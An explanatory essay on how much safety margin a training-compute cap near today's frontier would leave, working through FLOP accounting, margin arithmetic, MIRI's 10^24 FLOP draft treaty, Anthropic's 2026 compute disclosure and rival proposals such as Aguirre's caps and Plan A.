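# How much safety margin a training-compute cap at today's frontier would leave

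## What a training-compute cap limits, and what its safety margin is

A training-compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence model with more than a stated amount of computation. Some proposals for preventing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, rely on such a cap, and some of these set it near what the largest present models used, roughly 10^25 to 10^27 arithmetic operations for one model. Their rationale is that more computation in training has mostly meant a more capable model, so a cap should keep capability below the level where it becomes dangerous. Whether it does depends on the distance between the cap and that level, which is the cap's safety margin, and on how much better models can get while the cap stays the same.

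A training-compute cap limits the computation used to train a model as a stand-in for limiting its capability. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by staff of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the numbers in their draft treaty to halt superintelligence. It argues that limiting capability directly would be better, but that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. A developer can calculate a run's computation before it begins, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. MIRI concedes that computation is only a rough guide to capability, since good data and algorithms can make a smaller run produce the better model. Most of the disagreement about where to set a cap is about how rough a guide it is.

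### What counts as training

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of chips. A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model reads trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tries to predict each one from those before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. The loss does not depend on what happens in the next stage, adds Jared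 Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and this matters for any cap.

Post-training, the stage after pretraining, is today mostly reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute is the total FLOP used in pretraining and post-training.

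Running a trained model also takes computation, called inference compute. The model's owner can increase it at will by letting the model reason longer before it answers or by running many copies at once. The owner can also put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a memory, a way of planning, or other copies of itself to work with. Elicitation is the effort to get the most out of a model by such means. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate predictions for lightly and heavily elicited agents. It treats the predictions for lightly elicited agents as conservative because nobody had tuned those agents or given them extra inference compute.

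A cap on training compute does not limit inference compute or scaffolds, which make a model more useful, and possibly more dangerous, without adding to its training compute.

### How to count the operations

A short rule gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which finds how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much computation, which adds another 4. Only *active* parameters count because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network.

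DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked case because the company published the inputs. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would have given a figure eighteen times too high. MIRI estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built by further training V3, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that of OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

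The rule fits pretraining best. It fits reinforcement learning less well because the model must first generate attempts to learn from, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and the developer may discard many of them. The total also depends on what counts as one model. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of training runs, counts V3 and R1 as a single model because R1 involved no new pretraining run, but notes that regulators might count each variant separately. Under a cap, counting variants separately could create a loophole, since a developer who could restart the count with each new round of training could exceed any limit in stages. MIRI's draft addresses this with a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which also applies to older models that were already over the main limit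 when the treaty took effect.

### What the powers of ten amount to

The figures below assume Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that is the usual yardstick. Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s. Large training runs might sustain 40 per cent of that, and renting one chip plausibly costs $2 an hour. All three inputs are round numbers, so the results are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in a month | Time on 100,000 H100s | Rental cost |
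|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 7 hours | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 3 days | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 1 month | $140 million |
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 9 to 10 months | $1.4 billion |

MIRI's own estimates agree with these figures. It estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run would cost about a million dollars and use 1,000 chips, while a 10^26 FLOP run would use 100,000. MIRI also calculates that 16 H100s, the cluster size at which monitoring begins in its draft, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if they ran at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take five years.

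Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. A company with 100,000 H100s could just about reach 10^27 FLOP in that time, and would have to buy more chips to go further.

The leading companies have many more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them could be used for one training run at 40 per cent of peak, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in under two days and 10^27 in about seventeen days. The companies also have the money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 2 per cent of that at the rental prices above.

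A cap on each training run limits the compute used to train any one model but does very little to limit a company's total compute use. Over a year, 1.7 million H100s at the same utilisation perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for two hundred runs of 10^26. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, a company could still use nearly all of that for experiments, generating training data, serving customers or running AI researchers.

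### Caps and reporting thresholds

A cap forbids training above a set amount of compute. Existing laws instead use compute figures as reporting thresholds. A developer may train as far above a threshold as it likes, but it takes on legal duties, such as testing the model, publishing a safety plan or telling the authorities about serious incidents.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risks". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold a starting point, but since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by IT之家, reports the reasons its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave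 in December. He said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to constrain Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, and he considers that reasonable.

MIRI's draft treaty contains both kinds of rule. It forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI set this limit well below the present frontier mainly because nobody knows where danger begins. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. These requirements are much stricter than any in the European or American laws.

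A reporting threshold should not be reused as a cap, because a cap set too high may be impossible to correct in time. If a legislature sets a reporting threshold too high, some capable models escape scrutiny until it lowers the number, which is roughly what Anthropic is now asking for. If negotiators set a cap too high, it permits the training run it was meant to prevent, and they may not get a chance to correct it. The two numbers also tend to move in opposite directions over time. In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI expected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, and observed that regulators would have to cope with that many or raise their thresholds over time. A cap has to be lowered to keep the same protection, because better methods make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute.

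### The margin

It helps to write the margin down. Some notation:

- C is the cap, in FLOP.
- D is the onset compute: the least training compute at which somebody could reach a given dangerous capability with the methods of a given date.
- M is the safety margin, in factors of ten.

Then

M = log10(D / C)

With a margin of 2, the capability takes 100 times the compute the cap allows. With a margin of 0, a run exactly at the cap is enough. If the margin is negative, the cap permits the dangerous run, because the run needs less compute than the cap allows.

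The difficulty is that D falls over time, even if the cap never moves:

D = D0 / (a^t × e)

Here D0 is the onset compute on the day the cap takes effect, for a model with nothing added after training. The letter a stands for yearly algorithmic progress, the factor by which better methods and data cut the compute needed for the same capability each year, and t is the number of years that have passed. The last term, e, is the compute-equivalent gain from whatever people add to the finished model, such as tools, a scaffold or longer reasoning: the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement. In logarithms everything becomes addition and subtraction:

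M = log10 D0 − log10 C − t × log10 a − log10 e

As an invented example, suppose the cap is 10^26 and the onset compute on the first day is 10^28, so the margin appears to be two orders of magnitude. If scaffolds and longer reasoning are worth a factor of ten, they remove one of those orders of magnitude immediately. If methods then improve threefold a year, an older published estimate that MIRI cites and expects newer data to exceed, the remaining margin shrinks by about 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and runs out after about two years and a month. If they improve tenfold a year, it runs out after one year.

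Cutting the cap, C, by a factor of ten always adds 1 to the margin, which makes it last about two years longer if methods improve threefold a year and one year longer if they improve tenfold. This seems a fairly modest gain for a large concession, and it explains why people who think methods improve quickly tend to want limits on research as well as on training runs.

The uncertainty about D0 is much larger than any of this. MIRI says plainly that nobody knows its value for superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notable dangerous capability. Scaling laws, which relate pretraining compute to loss, are the obvious tool for estimating it, but MIRI gives two reasons why they fall short. First, a loss figure is meaningless until someone ties it to real-world abilities, which is notoriously hard. Second, the curves hold only while algorithms and data stay fixed, and both are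 improving fast.

D0 presumably differs between capabilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks and doing AI research without human help. A cap may therefore leave a comfortable margin against one and none against another. AI research deserves special care because a model that could do it without human help would raise a, which would shrink the margin for every other capability.

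The formula is best treated as bookkeeping. It treats a as constant, though it may vary. It also treats e as a single number, although the gain from longer reasoning depends on the task and on how much the user will pay. An improvement in reinforcement learning could appear in both terms, so a careless estimate would include it twice. A tool may also let a model do something that no amount of extra training would have taught it, and then the compute-equivalent gain has no clear meaning.

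Present models still provide one piece of evidence about D. Suppose the largest run so far used F operations and the resulting model is not dangerous. D is then greater than F, and a cap at F has a margin above zero, though perhaps only just, if two assumptions hold. Testers must have drawn out everything the model can do. Somebody must also have used the best available methods in a run of size F, because otherwise nobody has yet seen what such a run can produce. News from Anthropic in December 2026 put the second assumption in serious doubt.

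### Where the frontier is

Developers mostly keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have had to infer it. The first model to pass 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest run would reach nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models from after early 2025.

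AI companies usually keep training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute involved. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, attributes to McCandlish a clarification that the figure covers post-training as well as pretraining. So at least one company has built models that surpassed all earlier ones, including Grok 4, with less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

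Kaplan's explanation, as 机器之心 reports it, is that rapid algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Kaplan also claimed that, as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it placed no limit on the speed of its own research. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, but it would use that compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If this is right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP on individual runs would not slow such a developer down.

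Anthropic gave no figure for any particular model, and "most" allows for exceptions at the top of the range. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer who reconstructs model sizes from chip counts and prices, made this point in reply to backslashN. The statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. It likely does mean that some of the Opus models, one tier down, used less than that.

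Nesov had put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on guesses of roughly 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov's guesses changed to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the rule of 6. Outsiders can observe neither input, and changing each by a factor of two or less cut the total by a factor of four. Nesov was also unsure whether Anthropic had trained in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so the same cluster can yield quite different FLOP counts in the same month. Outside estimates of closed models' training compute should probably have error bars of at least a factor of four.

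For the larger models, Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10^26, and that the big model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will probably take around 1.5 × 10^27. Nesov has revised the second guess too, lowering it from 6 × 10^27.

If the leading models had all used about 10^26 FLOP, a cap at that frontier would keep training runs at their current size. But a developer whose best model used, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP could double its training compute under a cap of 10^26, and could multiply it by twenty under a cap of 10^27. As far as outsiders know, its methods have not been used in a run that large before. At fivefold growth a year, a company now training at 10^26 FLOP would take about seventeen months to reach a cap of 10^27, and its methods would keep improving in the meantime.

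backslashN thought the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which is D again, and sketched how the numbers might run for one known level of ability. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and if the methods that became available after its pretraining stretch each operation about three times as far, then a new model of the same strength would need about 10^26. On those guesses, a cap of 10^26 would have kept Fable 5.0 out of reach by a factor of three when Anthropic trained it, and would permit an equally strong model now.

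## The case for a cap well below the frontier

If better methods steadily cut the compute needed to train a dangerous model, a cap at the frontier starts with a margin nobody can measure, and that margin shrinks every month. MIRI therefore proposes a much lower cap of 10^24 FLOP in its draft agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Grok 4, the largest known training run when the paper was written, used 500 times as much compute.

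### What the draft forbids and what it leaves alone

A developer may train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under supervision. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which is meant to keep out newly invented methods. A technical body set up by the signatories can halt a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, unless either country vetoes them.

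The agreement would not switch off any existing model. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts about 30 above 10^25. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so nobody could stop people from running them. The draft instead limits changes to them by capping post-training at 10^23 FLOP.

On the day the agreement took effect, the most capable AI in the world would be the best model finished before that day, plus up to 10^23 FLOP of further training and whatever tools its users gave it. That model would be equally capable whether the cap was 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. A lower cap only postpones the day when a new, permitted run produces something better. Delay in signing would also reduce the margin, because every model released in the meantime stays in use.

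### The argument for a low number

MIRI says it aims to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows how much training compute it would take to produce a dangerous model, so a developer who raises compute in steps will learn that a step was too large only once that model exists. Scher (2025) compared this to driving towards a cliff in fog in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out.

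MIRI did not think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotes suggested that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Later events have mostly strengthened this premise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the United States government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and let it return after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. But the ban is evidence about hacking, and superintelligence may need far more compute.

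Scher and colleagues give another reason to stop early. If someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, simply by being run, governments would have to control what people run as well as what they train. That would require far more invasive monitoring, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible. A cap therefore needs to take effect before such a model exists.

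MIRI also assumed that the agreement would take effect one to two years after the time of writing. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP by then would match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods. Part of the gap between the cap and the frontier allows for this delay.

Another argument for a low cap is that setting it too high could be an irreversible mistake. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, discusses a limit on privately owned chips in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. It argues that if the limit is too low, a few people make slower progress on interesting projects, whereas if it is too high, everyone dies. The same reasoning applies to training runs, because governments can raise a low cap next year,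 but nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model once copies exist. The draft's procedure is similarly cautious. The head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change holds for only thirty days. Any lasting change needs the consent of both the United States and China, so neither could loosen the cap alone.

The asymmetry is real, but the website understates the downside of a low limit. MIRI says that too low a cap would leave a huge amount of value unused. Governments might also reject the limit, in which case it would protect nobody. It is a tenth of the European Union's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's, so governments would have to ban runs that those laws do not yet require developers to report.

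MIRI says that adopting a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute, using the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. Leaving runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored would be a further gamble, because somebody might breach the agreement's research restrictions to develop better methods and use them in those runs. 10^22 FLOP therefore has to be too little for superintelligence even with those methods.

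MIRI also separates two aims that a cap could serve. One is to prevent superintelligence or any other unacceptably dangerous AI. The other is to prevent any advance on existing models, which somebody worried about jobs might want, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI's aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it recommends staying below the frontier only as a precaution. For now the two aims lead to the same cap. But if somebody found good evidence that superintelligence needs, say, 10^30 FLOP, MIRI would have a reason to raise the cap and the person worried about jobs would not.

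### How long sixteen chips would take

A ban on large runs means little if people can carry them out unobserved. The draft therefore requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues state the assumptions behind MIRI's figure of 730 days for such a cluster to reach the cap: 8-bit arithmetic, and chips running at half their peak speed. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed, so:

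16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

The arithmetic is right, and the figure is better read as what a skilled team could achieve. Scher and colleagues call the settings realistic but optimistic. The figure can easily be mistaken for a theoretical limit because 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, which no real run sustains, gives the same answer. Using 8-bit arithmetic would not let a developer do more under the cap, because the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

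The chip limit protects the post-training ceiling much less well. At the same speed, 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, and in two years they could do ten times that. Someone with an openly released frontier model and about $500,000 of chips could break the post-training ceiling within three months, without owning enough hardware to attract monitoring. In practice it would probably take longer, since reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently and the largest models may not fit in the memory of 16 chips. Still, people could modify the strongest models in circulation this way.

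One reader of the draft thought the limit of 16 H100s was too strict. At half of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need about 1,980 years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest known run, and runs of that size had caused no catastrophe. The reader suggested a limit of 64 chips, which would need about fifty years to match the frontier even if methods became ten times as efficient.

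MIRI's side replied that the target should be 10^24 FLOP rather than 5 × 10^26, and that the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic. On those terms, 64 chips reach the cap in six months. The reader's fifty-year figure also assumes that methods improve only tenfold. At threefold a year, that takes about two years, so the figure holds only if the research restrictions almost stop progress. The reader's proposal seems reasonable for keeping unmonitored chips from reproducing today's frontier with today's methods, but MIRI wants to guard against much smaller runs that use better methods.

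A broader objection is that any such control amounts to a surveillance state. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers it in defence of a different proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. He compares chip rules to US rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most other people notice nothing. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper computer does not contain one. This is a fair answer to anyone worried about a laptop, but a less complete defence of MIRI's draft, because 16 H100s is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, by MIRI's own comparison. Scher set the limit at eight in the 2025 talk. The later draft allows sixteen, partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find, and leaves open a return to eight.

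### The same number in 2023

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP two years before MIRI did. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) calls this cap the Moratorium Threshold. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Sixteen H100s would pass the lower threshold in under eighteen hours at the speed MIRI assumes.

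Miotti's treaty is stricter than MIRI's draft on existing models, because it bans possessing and using a model above the cap as well as developing one. OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which it had released that March and which was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues defend a limit below the current maximum by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. That precedent fits Miotti's treaty better than their own draft, which doesn't require anyone to scrap anything.

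Miotti's definition of FLOP is also outdated. It counts 32-bit operations, while developers now train mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Under a literal reading, most of a modern run would not count toward the cap. If regulators instead converted by the number of bits, an 8-bit run could perform four times as many operations as the cap appears to allow. MIRI's counting rule closes this gap.

Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as methods improved and proposed reviewing them at least once a year. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP in November 2023 would have had to fall to about 10^23 by November 2025 to give the same protection. MIRI proposed 10^24 again, and its May 2026 summary kept that number. So the figure does not seem to be based on a regularly updated estimate of how much training compute is dangerous.

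### Why two factors of ten

The weakest step in MIRI's case is the one from "nobody knows" to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP frontier. Ignorance of the onset compute is as much a reason to prefer 10^22 to 10^24 as it is to prefer 10^25 to 10^26. The analogy of the driver in the fog does not justify the number either, because it supports slowing down, whereas MIRI proposes going back to a level of compute that training has already passed.

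The case for a cap well below the frontier has to rest on improving methods, which bring dangerous models closer even when nobody enlarges a training run. MIRI does not calculate how much time a lower cap would add, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the strongest models at the time of drafting took 10^26 FLOP and were not dangerous. A later run at the cap cannot match them until better methods have closed the gap between the cap and 10^26. The table gives the time this takes if methods improve threefold a year, the rate MIRI cited when it set the thresholds, and if they improve twentyfold a year, the central expectation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025).

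| Cap (FLOP) | Factors of ten below 10^26 | Gap closes at 3× a year | Gap closes at 20× a year | Time for 16 H100s to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1 | 2.1 years | 9 months | 20 years |
| 10^24 | 2 | 4.2 years | 18 months | 2 years |
| 10^23 | 3 | 6.3 years | 2.3 years | 73 days |
| 10^22 | 4 | 8.4 years | 3.1 years | 7 days |

With threefold progress a year, a cap a hundred times below the frontier looks like a sensible choice. If the agreement took two years to take effect, progress in that time would use up nearly all the margin under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. About two years of margin would remain under a cap of 10^24, or more if the research restrictions slowed progress.

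At twentyfold a year, the same reasoning gives a lower cap. The gap would close in eighteen months, possibly before the agreement began. Absorbing a two-year delay would take a gap of about 400-fold, which means a cap of about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and even that would leave no further margin. MIRI's estimate is very uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to two-hundredfold. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks the analysis behind it gives too high a figure but agrees that threefold is too low. On present evidence, MIRI's argument probably implies that the cap should be lower than MIRI proposes, or that negotiators should set it only on the day the agreement starts.

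The argument for a lower cap stops short of 10^22 FLOP because a cap that low would be too hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s reach that total in a week. For an unmonitored cluster to need two years, the limit on its size would have to be about a sixth of one H100, roughly the power of a high-end gaming graphics card, and inspectors would be looking for private computers. Training spread over many sites is also a problem. Alexander puts the largest successful run of this kind at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, which is reassuring if the cap is at the frontier. But 0.1 per cent of 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 10^23 to 5 × 10^23, already above a cap of 10^22 and within a factor of ten of MIRI's. Another commenter pointed out that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, one H100 could do the training in about 28 hours, and no cap could be enforced. MIRI says that it gave ease of monitoring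 little weight, which is true in that monitoring alone would favour a much higher cap, but ease of monitoring still seems to determine how low the cap can go.

Lowering the cap also doesn't stop better tools and prompting from improving the old models that stay in use. Scher and colleagues recognise this, and would have the technical body watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better.

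A direct estimate of the onset compute would be more informative than any of this. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* provides one for transformative AI as a probability distribution. Its method gives an upper bound, so Epoch AI moves the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 5/7. If that factor scales the distance between exponents, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. This correction of two orders of magnitude is as large as the gap between MIRI's cap and a frontier of 10^26 FLOP.

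Such estimates cannot determine where to set the cap, but they show when a low cap matters most. If superintelligence takes 10^30 FLOP with the methods available when the cap starts, and methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP prevents it for 8.4 years and a cap of 10^24 for 12.6. If it takes 10^27 FLOP, the caps prevent it for 2.1 and 6.3 years. The lower cap adds 4.2 years in both cases, but in the second it triples the time available for making superintelligence safe. Somebody who thinks superintelligence probably requires far more compute than either cap allows can accept all of MIRI's reasoning about error and still think the extra years don't justify the lower cap.

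## The case for a cap at or just above the frontier

Other proposals put the cap near the compute used to train the largest existing models. That would still block the much bigger runs that companies are planning, and everyone could keep the AI they have.

### From GPT-4 to 10^27 FLOP

The idea goes back to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the largest known model, so the frontier was a little more than 10^25 FLOP. The letter compared systems by capability and gave no FLOP figure. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was outperforming the original GPT-4 on standard tests after training with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have permitted a model that the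 letter's wording ruled out.

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, proposed banning any model whose total compute exceeds 10^27 FLOP and banning anyone from running a model faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. An international agency could later change either limit. Developers would have to start reporting at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The 10^27 FLOP cap was higher than the compute of any model Aguirre knew of, and it is twice that of Grok 4, released a few months later.

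Aguirre's way of counting compute makes a 10^27 cap stricter than it looks, because the total includes preparing the data and training any other model that supplied some of it. If a model is distilled from a larger one, meaning that it learned from the larger model's outputs, its total includes the larger model's entire total. In the thread under backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may owe something to distillation from the bigger Mythos 5. If so, Aguirre would count Mythos 5's training toward Opus's total. But trial models that people look at and discard do not count, so a company could still run as many experiments as it liked.

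Other campaigners rely less on a single number. ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, would send all frontier development through one international body and add outright bans. PauseAI, a protest movement, has suggested thresholds above which governments would prohibit training, according to Longterm Wiki. In 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a "conditional" treaty under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could halt development if they found the risk unacceptable. This is closer to a reporting threshold with a power to halt development than to a cap. Its protection depends on auditors recognising danger in time, while any protection from a fixed cap would not.

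### What a limit on speed adds

Aguirre's speed limit restricts inference compute, which a training cap leaves unrestricted. The speed limit covers all the computation behind a connected system's outputs, so an owner could not get around it by dividing the work among cooperating copies.

The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is loose, though. It is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 FLOP to produce a token, so those chips could in principle produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. Even at a tenth of peak speed, 100,000 copies could work together on one project. Aguirre thinks the two limits would probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence but might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, so he adds strict legal liability and licensing to deal with those.

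The limits also work together to restrict automated research. Aguirre traces the compute behind an output back through all its inputs, stopping only where a person made a significant change. A group of AI agents building on its own work at the full 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore reach 10^27 FLOP after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, even if training the model had used no compute. A person would then have to make a significant change before the work could lawfully continue. An ordinary training cap would not interrupt automated research in this way. Much would depend on what regulators accepted as a significant change, since a company in a hurry could have its staff make small edits.

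### Reasons to draw the line here

People have used the leading models on an enormous scale and in ways their developers never thought of, and have tried hard to break them. No laboratory test comes close to that, and nobody has comparable evidence about models a hundred times larger. A cap just above these models would also take nothing away from their users, though a much lower cap would make little difference at first, since MIRI's draft also leaves existing models in use.

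Very large runs are also the hardest to hide. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in a month takes well over 100 megawatts of power, while the chips for 10^24 FLOP would fit in a large room. How easily a run can be hidden affects the safety margin as well as the cost of inspection, because a cap has no reliable margin if people can secretly exceed it.

Governments might find a high cap easier to accept, since it binds only a handful of companies. Aguirre proposes that the United States start alone by asking companies to stop any run above 10^27, and says it could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. A cap slightly above the frontier also gives a country that is behind room to catch up. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. But a tie may put off the United States. Mowshowitz's *Introduction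 for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) relays the objection that China will not agree to stay behind and America will insist on staying ahead, and accepts that finding terms for both would be difficult at best.

Supporters can also argue that governments could start with a cap they can agree on and lower it later. This seems the weakest part of the case. Aguirre warns in the same essay that a system is exceedingly difficult to roll back once people are using it. By the time negotiators agreed to a lower cap, developers would have trained models with compute between the two caps and bought the chips to train more. A schedule of reductions written into the original agreement would at least avoid a new negotiation each time.

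### Plan A, which lets compute grow

The most detailed plan for continuing from the frontier uses a rising ceiling on capability instead of a fixed compute cap. *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, recommends this course and calls it Plan A. The project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They set and raise the ceiling together, then pause in the mid-2030s with AI at about the level of the best human experts.

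Training runs would get much bigger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research group, calculates from the project's figures that the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The governments would instead hold back better methods and, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, forbid rapid improvement driven by automated AI research.

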